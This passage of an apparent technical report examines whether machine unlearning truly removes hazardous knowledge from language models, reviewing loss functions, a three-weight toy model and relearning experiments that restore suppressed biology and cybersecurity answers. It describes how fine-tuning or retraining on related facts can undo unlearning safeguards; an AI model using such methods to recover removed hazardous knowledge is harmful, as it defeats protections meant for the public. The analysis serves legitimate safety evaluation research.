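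The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some partly overlapped with other texts, and some followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So the model completed most of these passages because other copies remained in the data, and a developer who searches hard enough can find most of those copies. Finding copies of a fixed string of words is much easier than finding every statement of a fact that many authors have put in their own words.

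Suppose that, in the running case, an encyclopedia article in the retain set mentions one of the hazardous facts. A model retrained on everything except the forget set would learn the fact from the article. If the standard for unlearning is to match this retrained model, an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would count as a success even though it still contained the fact.

Facts can also follow from other facts. If a developer removes the statement that Anna is married to Ben but leaves the statement that Ben is married to Anna, the model can work out the first from the second. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter goal for such cases, which is that no one should be able to deduce the target from the remaining facts using a stated set of logical rules. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that two common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, do not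 test whether related knowledge can reconstruct the target.

Deeb and Roger apply the mutual-information definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as the choice between two neighbouring years. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can tell that it isn't a million years old, and unlearning its founding date wouldn't change that. Excluding guessable facts keeps the definition clear, but it also leaves out much of what a regulator might worry about, because a lot of dangerous knowledge can be partly derived from ordinary science.

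The definition is also of little use for skills. A skill such as coding has no single answer that could have been different, and Deeb and Roger concede that they could hardly divide it into independent facts, some for retraining and some for testing. They had to filter the original WMDP questions for their experiment, partly because some of them test skills. For the computer-security half of the running case, "no information in the weights" may therefore not be a well-defined claim. Comparing how much training it takes to bring a skill back still makes sense there, because a verifier can measure it.

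### Removing data and removing knowledge

Several of these difficulties come from treating two goals of unlearning as one. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) separates them. Unlearning for privacy aims to produce a model like one retrained without a particular subset of the training data. Unlearning for content regulation aims to remove any information that would let the model produce forbidden content, whichever data it came from.

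The two are easy to confuse because the algorithms need a forget set in both cases. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that the contents of that set largely determine what a method can be expected to remove. The vocabulary also blurs the difference. *KUDA* (2026), for instance, uses "forgetting knowledge" and "forgetting set" for the same subset of the training data.

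*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows that either goal can be met without the other. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients. The company has removed the influence of her data, but a user who enters her address and age may still get a correct inference about her health. This may be good enough if her complaint was that she never consented to the use of her records, but not if she wanted nobody to learn about her illness.

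The law does not always require deletion. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on how far Google must go when people ask it to remove search results about them. As Bogen and colleagues describe the ruling, Google had to suppress the information in the relevant countries' search results but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

For hazardous knowledge, the problem is deciding how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a high-school chemistry curriculum, from which someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting only the texts that mention those molecules would leave the means of deriving them, but deleting the whole curriculum would be excessive.

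Shumailov and colleagues extend this argument to what users type into the prompt. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, or retrains the model from scratch without it, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can therefore describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can then reason about tigers as before.

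They argue from examples and report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how often the trick works on a hard scientific task. The user also has to supply the missing piece, which may be what an attacker lacks. For some purposes, the ability to use supplied information is welcome. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) criticises earlier evaluations for testing only direct recall and overlooking how unlearning affects a model's use of information supplied from outside. Still, the argument limits what anyone claiming removal can promise, because a model whose weights hold nothing about a fact may be useful to someone who supplies that fact.

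### Whether "hard enough to reach" would do

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own standard may be stricter than safety requires, because it may be enough to make the information hard enough to access. Ren and colleagues likewise argue that suppression may be sufficient in many products, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge when used as expected.

The objection has some force, because guarding against practical dangers doesn't require zero mutual information. If the weights contained the answer only in encrypted form and the key had been destroyed, no real attacker could recover it. The mutual information would still be above zero, because someone with unlimited computing power could in principle recover the answer.

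Whether suppression is enough depends on what access an attacker has. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, lets customers send only prompts and offers no fine-tuning, an attacker has to find a prompt that draws out the suppressed knowledge. The company can filter the answers, close suspicious accounts and repair a weakness once it learns of one. Under those conditions suppression may well be adequate, although Deeb and Roger warn that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and that researchers have tended to overestimate it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that suppression stops casual attempts through prompts but not a determined attacker who searches systematically for prompts that work.

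If the company sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can change the weights without seeing them, and the protection depends on what training the company allows. If the company publishes the weights, the objection fails. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot include its own filters, so each developer who uses it would have to add them, and an attacker won't. The attacker can also retrain the model unobserved for as long as the budget allows, and the company cannot recall the copies.

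These differences in access help explain why two surveys seem to disagree. Ren and colleagues say suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold that the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge is to make the model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and they find that no method they reviewed achieves this. But they include attackers with full access to the weights, whereas Ren and colleagues have in mind a product under normal use.

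A developer who relies on the objection should therefore say how hard the knowledge must be to recover, and for whom. A natural threshold is the effort needed to teach the fact to a model that never had it, because above that level the unlearned weights give an attacker no head start. A lower threshold needs a stated budget and form of access, and it makes the claim depend on how the company distributes the model. If the developer in the running case keeps the weights private this year and publishes them next year, the transcript will still replay perfectly, but the argument that the knowledge is hard to reach will no longer hold.

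## Why the unlearning objectives can be met by suppression

The transcript of an unlearning run includes the loss function, so a verifier can see what the developer optimised. In the common methods, the loss depends on the model's predictions or activations for a sample of texts. None of these losses has a term for the information left in the weights, so a run can reach a low loss even if it only stops the model from using that information without removing it.

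### Four loss functions

Write $\theta$ for all the model's weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This number falls as the forget texts become less probable. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the idea that, because training raised these probabilities, lowering them should roughly reverse the training. Ren and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this for language models. The idea is weaker still in the running case, where the model may never have trained on the forget texts and so may have no such training to reverse.

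Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss is low when the model assigns low probability to the forget texts and high probability to the retain texts. The weight of the retain set is $\alpha$, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain gradient ascent.

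Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares each probability with the one from the original model, $p_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive setting. The loss approaches zero as the forget texts become much less probable than they were, whereas the gradient-ascent loss can fall forever. Each example's contribution to the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

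$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^\beta}{p_\theta^\beta + p_0^\beta}.$$

This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once a text has a hundredth of its original probability, so further steps do very little to lower that probability.

Representation misdirection (RMU) uses activations instead of probabilities. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes the token $t$, $h_0(t)$ the same activations in the original model, and $n_x$ the number of tokens in the text $x$. The loss is

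$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $u$ is a random direction that stays the same throughout the run and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The first term is low when the activations on forget text are all close to the same point, whatever the text is about. The second is low when the activations on retain text have hardly changed.

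Li and colleagues found that large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text. They updated only three layers, so they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

With any of these methods, two models that give the same probabilities and activations on the sampled texts have the same loss, even if only one of them holds the hazardous knowledge in its weights.

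### The argument step by step

The case against treating a replayed transcript as proof of removal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A full replay shows that the final weights are the output of a procedure $U$, applied to the recorded starting weights and data.
2. $U$ stops when its loss is low.
3. The loss can be low while the weights still hold the information.
4. A true transcript is therefore compatible with a model that has kept the knowledge.

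The claim about replay holds if the verifier uses a tight tolerance and has confirmed where the starting weights came from.

The claim about stopping is a simplification, because developers often fix the number of steps in advance and choose among settings by testing the resulting models. Deeb and Roger, for example, adjusted the strength of each method to get low accuracy on the forget questions while losing at most 5% of the accuracy on retained ones. This rule also depends only on the model's answers, so the argument still holds if "its loss is low" is replaced by "its test scores look right". The argument would fail for a procedure whose steps are proven to remove the information.

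A particular run may have removed the knowledge, but the verifier cannot tell from the replay whether it did.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a model can reach a low unlearning loss and still retain the information. LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on, shows that this is possible. A developer can lower the unlearning loss by training the add-on, but as Ren and colleagues note, LoRA cannot erase what the frozen weights contain. Anyone who has the add-on as a separate file can delete it and get the original model back.

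The same thing can happen even when a developer's run changes the model's weights directly, as an example with a three-weight model shows.

### A model with three weights

Suppose a model stores the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to the first is yes and to the second no. The model has one weight for each fact, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -2$, and a shared gate, $g = 1$, which multiplies both. Its activation for fact $i$ is $g w_i$, and it answers yes with probability

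$$\sigma(g w_i), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

It therefore outputs "yes" with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ on the first question and $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ on the second. The correct answer to the second question, "no", therefore also has probability 0.88.

The developer now unlearns both facts by training only $g$. The loss is a miniature version of RMU's forget term, with zero as the target for the activations:

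$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g w_1)^2 + (g w_2)^2\big] = 4g^2$$

At $g = 1$ the slope of this loss is 8. One step with a learning rate of $1/8$ gives

$$g = 1 - \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 = 0.$$

Both activations are now zero, and both correct answers have a probability of 0.5, the same as guessing. The loss is exactly zero, its minimum, so the run stops. A verifier who repeats the step from the recorded starting weights also gets exactly $g = 0$.

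But $w_2$ is still $-2$, and its sign encodes the answer to the second question. The run has removed no information about that answer under Deeb and Roger's mutual-information definition.

Someone who knows only the first fact can also make the model state the second. They take one ordinary training step on the first fact, with a learning rate of 1. The loss is $-\log \sigma(g w_1)$, and its slope at $g = 0$ is

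$$-w_1\big(1 - \sigma(0)\big) = -2 \times 0.5 = -1,$$

so the step moves $g$ from 0 back to 1. The correct answer to the second question returns to a probability of 0.88, although the training step never used it.

A model that never learned the second fact has $w_2 = 0$. The same training step sets its gate to 1, but its answer to the second question stays at $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The step on the first fact therefore adds no information about the second, so the recovered answer must have come from $w_2$.

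| State of the model | $g$ | $w_2$ | Correct on fact 1 | Correct on fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| After unlearning | 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one training step on fact 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Same step, but fact 2 never learned | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

If the developer trains all three weights instead of only the gate, with the same loss and learning rate, $g$ still goes to 0 in one step, while $w_2$ moves only from $-2$ to $-1.75$. Every slope is then zero, so further unlearning steps change nothing. One training step on the first fact brings the second back to 0.82.

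The gate moves further than $w_2$ because it affects the activations for both facts, while $w_2$ affects only one. With 1,000 facts behind the same gate, each fact's own weight would move by 0.0005 before the loss reached zero. In a model built like this, the larger the forget set, the less unlearning changes each stored fact.

The toy example proves that suppression can meet the objective, but not that it often does. A real model has billions of weights and may have nothing like a single gate. Gradient ascent does much better in some simple models. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that, for linear models and for two-layer networks with high-dimensional data, one properly scaled ascent step can closely approximate the retrained model on the retained data. Experiments are needed to find out how often language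 models keep the knowledge.

### Signs of a gate in real models

There is some evidence that unlearning in language models works partly like the gate. Ren and colleagues describe experiments on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the activations for retained authors were still close to those for authors the model had never seen, but the activations for forgotten authors had moved to a separate cluster. If the model had simply lost what it knew about the forgotten authors, their activations should have looked like those for authors it had never seen.

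When the experimenters put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model also did worse on the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that forget text acts as a signal that switches on suppression. They also cite work that restored selected parts of the original model and found that unlearning had mainly changed coefficients near the output and left the stored knowledge in place.

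A probe on the toy's activations would fail after unlearning because both activations are zero, even though $w_2$ is unchanged. This weakens the inference made by Li and colleagues, who took the poor results of probes on RMU models as a sign that the method does more than hide the information superficially.

Gradient ascent can also lower its loss without removing the model's knowledge of the fact. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and most tokens in a sentence have nothing to do with the fact. For example, in the answer "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", making the first word a hundred times less probable lowers the sum by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, as much as making the name a hundred times less probable. After the first change, the model is less likely to start the sentence this way, but it may still supply the name if the prompt already contains the words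 before it.

Ren and colleagues report a similar result on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent usually invented an answer to the exact question from the forget set, but could still answer correctly when given only part of it.

### More steps

In the toy example, the slope is zero once $g = 0$, so the developer could not remove the knowledge by training for more steps.

Gradient ascent would continue past that point. As $g$ becomes negative, the model starts to give wrong answers, and at $g = -1$ it is wrong 88% of the time on both questions. The second fact is still in $w_2$, and anyone who noticed that the model was usually wrong could reverse its answers. The slope approaches a nonzero constant as $g$ falls, so gradient ascent would keep lowering the gate by about the same amount at every step, without end.

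Zhang and colleagues found the same runaway behaviour in real models. They also prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only logarithmically. On TOFU, when the model had to forget 1% of the authors in the dataset, gradient ascent brought it closest to a retrained reference at the sixth step, and the match then quickly became much worse. In a run on 5% of the authors, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. The best step at which to stop varied across tasks with no clear pattern.

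The same trade-off appears with hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that gradient ascent brings WMDP accuracy close to chance but also substantially lowers scores on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives conditions under which gradient-based unlearning converges, and others under which it diverges and extra steps make the result worse. These conditions depend on the curvature of the loss and on how closely the gradients of different examples align.

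Even when more steps do stop the model from giving the answers, they may only do so for questions phrased in a certain way. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned the names of some TOFU authors and then trained the model further on harmless data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors brought the unlearned names back within a few updates. Training on other questions about the same authors did not, so that test alone would have suggested successful removal. They also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this recovery much weaker. A developer can therefore get better results by choosing the forget texts well, though the loss still depends only on the model's predictions for those texts.

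### A stronger loss

A better objection is that someone could design a loss that suppression cannot satisfy. The nearest attempt is PINT, from *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026). For each position in a forget text, let $Z$ be the activations in the model's final layer and $X$ the next token. PINT penalises HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero exactly when $Z$ and $X$ are independent. The model's final activations on the forget set would then contain no information about the next token.

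Shkabrii and colleagues prove that this limits what the model can reproduce:

$$\text{EM}(\theta) - \text{EM}_\perp(\theta) \le C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}(Z, X)}$$

$\text{EM}$ is the fraction of forget tokens the model predicts correctly, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ is the fraction it would get right by guessing common words such as "was". The factor $C_\theta$ depends on how smoothly the predictions vary with the activations. HSIC is also provably small when RMU's forget loss is small at the final layer.

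So these losses are mathematically linked to forgetting. In experiments, PINT also reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model on WMDP's computer-security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while lowering its MMLU score by only 0.2 percentage points.

A further test came closer to examining the weights by measuring whether random noise added to the training data still correlated with the model's gradients after unlearning. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's original performance, whereas the best rival method kept 63%. This suggests that a better loss can leave less trace of the unlearned data in the model.

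But both sides of the inequality still describe the model's behaviour on the forget set. In the toy example, both activations are zero after unlearning, so they are independent of the correct answers and HSIC is zero. The model can do no better than guess, as the theorem requires, but $w_2$ is still $-2$. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information can never be recovered, and they recommend combining unlearning with careful data selection and access control.

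A loss could also act directly on the weights. In the toy, penalizing the size of $w_2$ until it reached zero would remove the second fact completely. To do the same in a language model, the developer would have to know which weights hold the hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as changing regions that researchers had linked to the knowledge.

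The developer also can't rely on the largest gradients to show which weights to change. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports large gradients in a model's final layers, yet unlearning worked poorly when it changed only the last two layers. The paper suggests that effective unlearning may have to change deeper or more widely spread weights. Penalising all the weights would eventually remove the hazardous knowledge, but it would also remove everything else the model knows.

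Deeb and Roger turn their retraining test into an objective that comes closer to what a regulator wants. The developer looks for the unlearning procedure that minimises the highest accuracy any attack can reach on facts the attacker does not already have. The one-step attack on the toy is an attack of this kind, and it would give the toy's unlearning run a very bad score. But nobody can search every possible attack, so a developer has to train against the ones it can think of and has the resources to run.

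## What relearning experiments recover

Relearning tests are hard to interpret, mainly because further training can also teach a model facts it never had. If the verifier in the running case trained the final weights on the WMDP questions and their answers, the score would rise whether the 300 steps had removed the knowledge or only hidden it.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report a result in *BLADE* that is hard to interpret for this reason. Their unlearning method, also called BLADE, trains a small add-on until the model is very unsure which word comes next in the forget texts. They tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using a score that combines the model's accuracy on what it should keep, the probability it gives to the forgotten answers, and the overlap between its wording and those answers. BLADE scored between 0.80 and 0.85 out of 1 and held up well against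 reworded questions and jailbreaks. The score fell by 69% on average after the researchers trained the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass.

The forget set contains the answers, so a model that had never been trained on these authors would also have learned something from it. TOFU includes a retrained reference model, and training it the same way would have shown how much. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report no such comparison, and they ran this attack with only one random seed. BLADE's add-on is a LoRA adapter, and switching it off restores the original model, which is simpler evidence that BLADE keeps the facts.

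### Keeping the tested facts out of the training

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others:

1. They assemble 785 facts that nobody could realistically work out from one another.
2. They run the unlearning method on all of them.
3. They split the facts at random into 628 for retraining and 157 for testing.
4. They train the unlearned model on the 628.
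5. They measure its accuracy on the 157.

For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help a model work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. The attack on the three-weight model worked the same way, by reopening a gate that the model's two facts shared.

Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass just by hiding the facts in one format. They built three datasets from knowledge that models acquire in their original training. One contains the years of twentieth-century events. Another uses MMLU questions, grouped into ten subject areas so that they never tested on an area used for retraining. The third comes from WMDP and needed the most pruning. After they removed near-duplicates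 and questions that test skills, 785 of 3,260 biology and computer-security questions remained. The filter was strict, and they say most of the discarded questions would have been fine to keep.

They summarise each result as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the 157 facts, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the 157 facts, after retraining}}$$

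Both models get the retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score by itself.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They considered only runs that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

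The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing gives 25%. Suppose the original model scores 65% after retraining and the unlearned model 57%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained 32 of the 40 points above guessing, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, the closest real counterpart to the running case. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost in unlearning. A developer could have recorded that unlearning run truthfully, and a verifier could have replayed every step, without either learning that most of the measured knowledge was still in the weights.

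Unlearning can fail even when the developer does not protect the model's other abilities. On the set of historical years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge dropped to 25%, no better than guessing, yet accuracy on the unlearned years was still high after retraining. Even with no term to protect retained knowledge, retraining still often brought the facts back.

### A control and a planted case

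These results depend on the assumption that training on the 628 facts teaches a model nothing about the other 157. To check this, Deeb and Roger needed facts that a model had certainly never seen, so they generated random names and gave each a random birth year. They trained an ordinary model on some of these birth years and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%.

The control's score is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but the excess is probably not real learning. Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and kept the highest score, which pushes the figure up, and they estimate a sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The control therefore supports the design, at least for birthdays. Its support is less certain for the WMDP questions, because a model that keeps its general knowledge of computing might work out some of the answers.

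Deeb and Roger also needed to know whether retraining would expose hidden knowledge that was definitely there. To make a model with such knowledge, they first taught it the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it got 98% of them right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays with gradient difference, allowing only the second half to change, so the unlearning could not alter the layers that had learned the birthdays. The unlearning also had to preserve other people's birthdays, which pushed the model towards hiding particular people's birthdays instead of the whole subject.

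After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the others. Its score on the forgotten ones was almost the same as the 31.2% scored by a control model that had never seen them. Retraining the unlearned model on part of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised its score from 35% to 83%, closing about three quarters of the gap between the control's score and the original 98%.

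### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

This 35% is the ratio of a retrained model's accuracy to the original model's, whereas the control's 31.2% is an accuracy. The original model cannot score above 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, which is within the sampling error of the control. The test therefore detected no more knowledge of the tested birthdays in the retrained models than in a model that had never been trained on them. Retraining had exposed the birthdays in the planted case, so its failure to do so here is reasonable evidence that the two methods removed them.

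An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the unlearned information. But its birthday set accidentally included a few names that appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for these two methods. The facts used in such a test therefore need to be checked as carefully as the training.

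Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, which are easy to undo. Some independent evidence suggests that models store what they learn in fine-tuning differently from what they learn in their original training. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe on a language model's activations to recognise text that the model had memorised in its original training. They then fine-tuned the model until it had memorised a new sentence. The probe did no better than chance on this sentence at almost every layer. The model had only 70 million weights, and the experiment does not show which kind of memory is easier to remove, but it suggests that results for one kind may not apply to the other.

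When researchers invent facts and add them to a model, they can run a proper control, because a copy of the model without those facts is easy to obtain. But a regulator cares about knowledge from the original training, and nobody has a copy of Zephyr-7B that learned everything except hazardous biology. Without that control, a verifier has to argue that the retraining data could not have taught the tested answers.

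### Training on unrelated text

One way to strengthen the argument is to retrain on text that has nothing to do with the questions. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, did this with ordinary web pages. They used two models of seven and eight billion weights and two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's behaviour on other text unchanged. The results for RMU were:

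| Model and WMDP subject | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, computer security | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, computer security | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

The scores after unlearning are below 25% because the models often gave no usable answer, which counted as wrong. Some of the rise therefore comes from the models answering again. The knowledge was sometimes visible even without further training. The Llama model treated with LLMU got only 3% of all the biology questions right, but 59% of the few it answered.

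The web pages are unlikely to have retaught the answers. Each score in the table returned to within about one percentage point of that model's original score, and the two models had started at different levels. If the web pages had taught the answers afresh, we would have little reason to expect each model to return to its own old score. Reteaching remains possible, because a large collection of web pages will contain some biology and Doshi and Stickland did not give the same training to a model that lacked the knowledge.

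Yoon and colleagues re-examined BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that had reported that relearning works best with text on the same topic as the forgotten material. BLUR's text collections differed in size, and each run went through its collection once, so larger collections gave the model more training steps. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of a run, although it often peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as passages describing Harry Potter.

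Filler of this kind cannot teach a model about Harry Potter. But BLUR measures recovery by how much a model's wording overlaps with the original model's answers, so a damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again may score somewhat higher without recalling anything. Training a retrained reference on the same filler would show how large this effect is.

### Why wording matters more than topic

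If the topic of the text matters so little, something else must decide how much comes back. The TOFU experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which questions about other authors' names restored the unlearned ones, points to the form of the sentences. They measured the similarity of two texts by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a text. Identical texts score 1.

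The questions about the unlearned names had an average similarity of 0.45 to questions about other authors' names, but only 0.23 to questions about the unlearned authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on. Training on the similarly worded questions about other authors restored more names with all three unlearning methods in the study. One of the methods, SCRUB, had suppressed the names in the fewest steps, but this training brought them back completely.

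These main experiments did not put a model retrained without the forgotten data through the same relearning, but their design makes up for much of that. The names are invented, the training questions concern different people, and an answer counts only if it contains the exact full name. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors would have almost no chance of producing "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" after learning that somebody else is called Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

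The weak result for questions on the same topic is more surprising, because those questions contain the names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. So a relearning test can fail to recover an answer even when the training text contains a strong clue to it.

Yoon and colleagues explain both results by measuring how unlearning affects the standard opening of an answer and the name that follows it. During unlearning, the model's loss rose much faster on the opening than on the name. Training on other authors' names repairs the opening, and the model then produces the unlearned name.

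This also casts some doubt on the birthday result. Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays as plain sentences but retrained with multiple-choice questions. Retraining on sentences worded like the forget set might have recovered more.

### One secret in a very small model

Rupa and Andy tested relearning in a model with only about 810,000 weights, which they had trained to complete a particular opening with a secret. They edited different parts of the model to stop it from giving the secret, then retrained it on the secret until it gave the right completion with a probability above 0.9. This took one to three steps, depending on the part they had edited, compared with two for the unedited model.

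Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one step was never removed. This is plausible, but the comparison with the unedited model does not establish it. The unedited model already knew the secret, so by this definition it should have needed no steps, and the paper does not explain why it needed two. Rupa and Andy also do not report how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need. Such a small model might also learn one short string quickly from scratch.

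A second test did include a control, a model that started from random weights. Both it and the edited model trained for 50 steps on background text that never mentioned the secret. The edited model's probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.0026, and the control's stayed below 0.016. The secret therefore did not come back beyond the level of a model that had never learned it.

Someone who ran only this second test could easily have concluded that the secret was gone. The secret's return within three steps makes that conclusion doubtful but, without a control, does not disprove it. Deeb and Roger's design would help, and it could be applied to another version of the model that Rupa and Andy built, which memorised nine texts. Retraining an edited copy on eight of them would show whether the ninth comes back.

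### Methods meant to resist relearning

Some developers try to make recovery harder. RepNoise, a 2024 method, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text so that later training on such text should fail. Deeb and Roger obtained a model treated with RepNoise from the method's creators, divided the creators' dataset into parts that shared little information, and applied their retraining test. They had to search more widely for good training settings than in their other experiments, but they reached the same accuracy as by training the untreated model. They did not test TAR, a similar method, but note that its creators had already found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

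The RepNoise result suggests that a test needs to try more than a few settings. A verifier who stopped after the first few might have seen little recovery and concluded that the method had removed the knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues had more success when they used GPT-4o to reword the forget set before unlearning. The model's loss on the names then grew about as fast as its loss on the rest of the answer. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other authors' names no longer brought back any of the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on questions about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning.

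This is a real improvement, but part of it may come from an easier test. The researchers used the same relearning questions as before, but rewriting the forget set had reduced the questions' similarity to it from 0.45 to 0.22. Under their theory, training on less similar text should recover less. A harder test would retrain on other authors' names, with questions in the new forms. The authors are also invented, and the model had learned about them through fine-tuning. In the birthday experiment, two methods seem to have removed knowledge learned this way.

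All these experiments used models with at most eight billion weights. Larger models store more facts and may store them differently, so their recovery rates could be higher or lower.

### What a verifier can conclude

The verifier in the running case is well placed to run a relearning test, because a complete transcript contains both the original and final weights, which are needed to calculate the recovery rate. If retraining on some hazardous facts restores others well beyond what a suitable control can reach, the developer's claim to have removed the restored facts is false.

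A failure to recover the facts is much weaker evidence. The verifier may have chosen poor settings or used questions whose wording differed too much from the forget set. The unlearning method may also have hidden the facts in a way that retraining does not undo. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model. In the three-weight model, this would mean giving each fact its own gate. Training on 628 of the facts would then open 628 gates, and the other 157 would stay shut even though the weights still contained the answers.

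## Procedures whose execution would prove more

Replay proves little about removal in the running case because nobody has proven that 300 steps of gradient ascent or RMU remove knowledge. The same replay would support a stronger claim if the transcript recorded a procedure with known consequences.

| Procedure | What follows if the developer carried it out faithfully |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, RMU and similar methods | The recorded steps produced the final weights |
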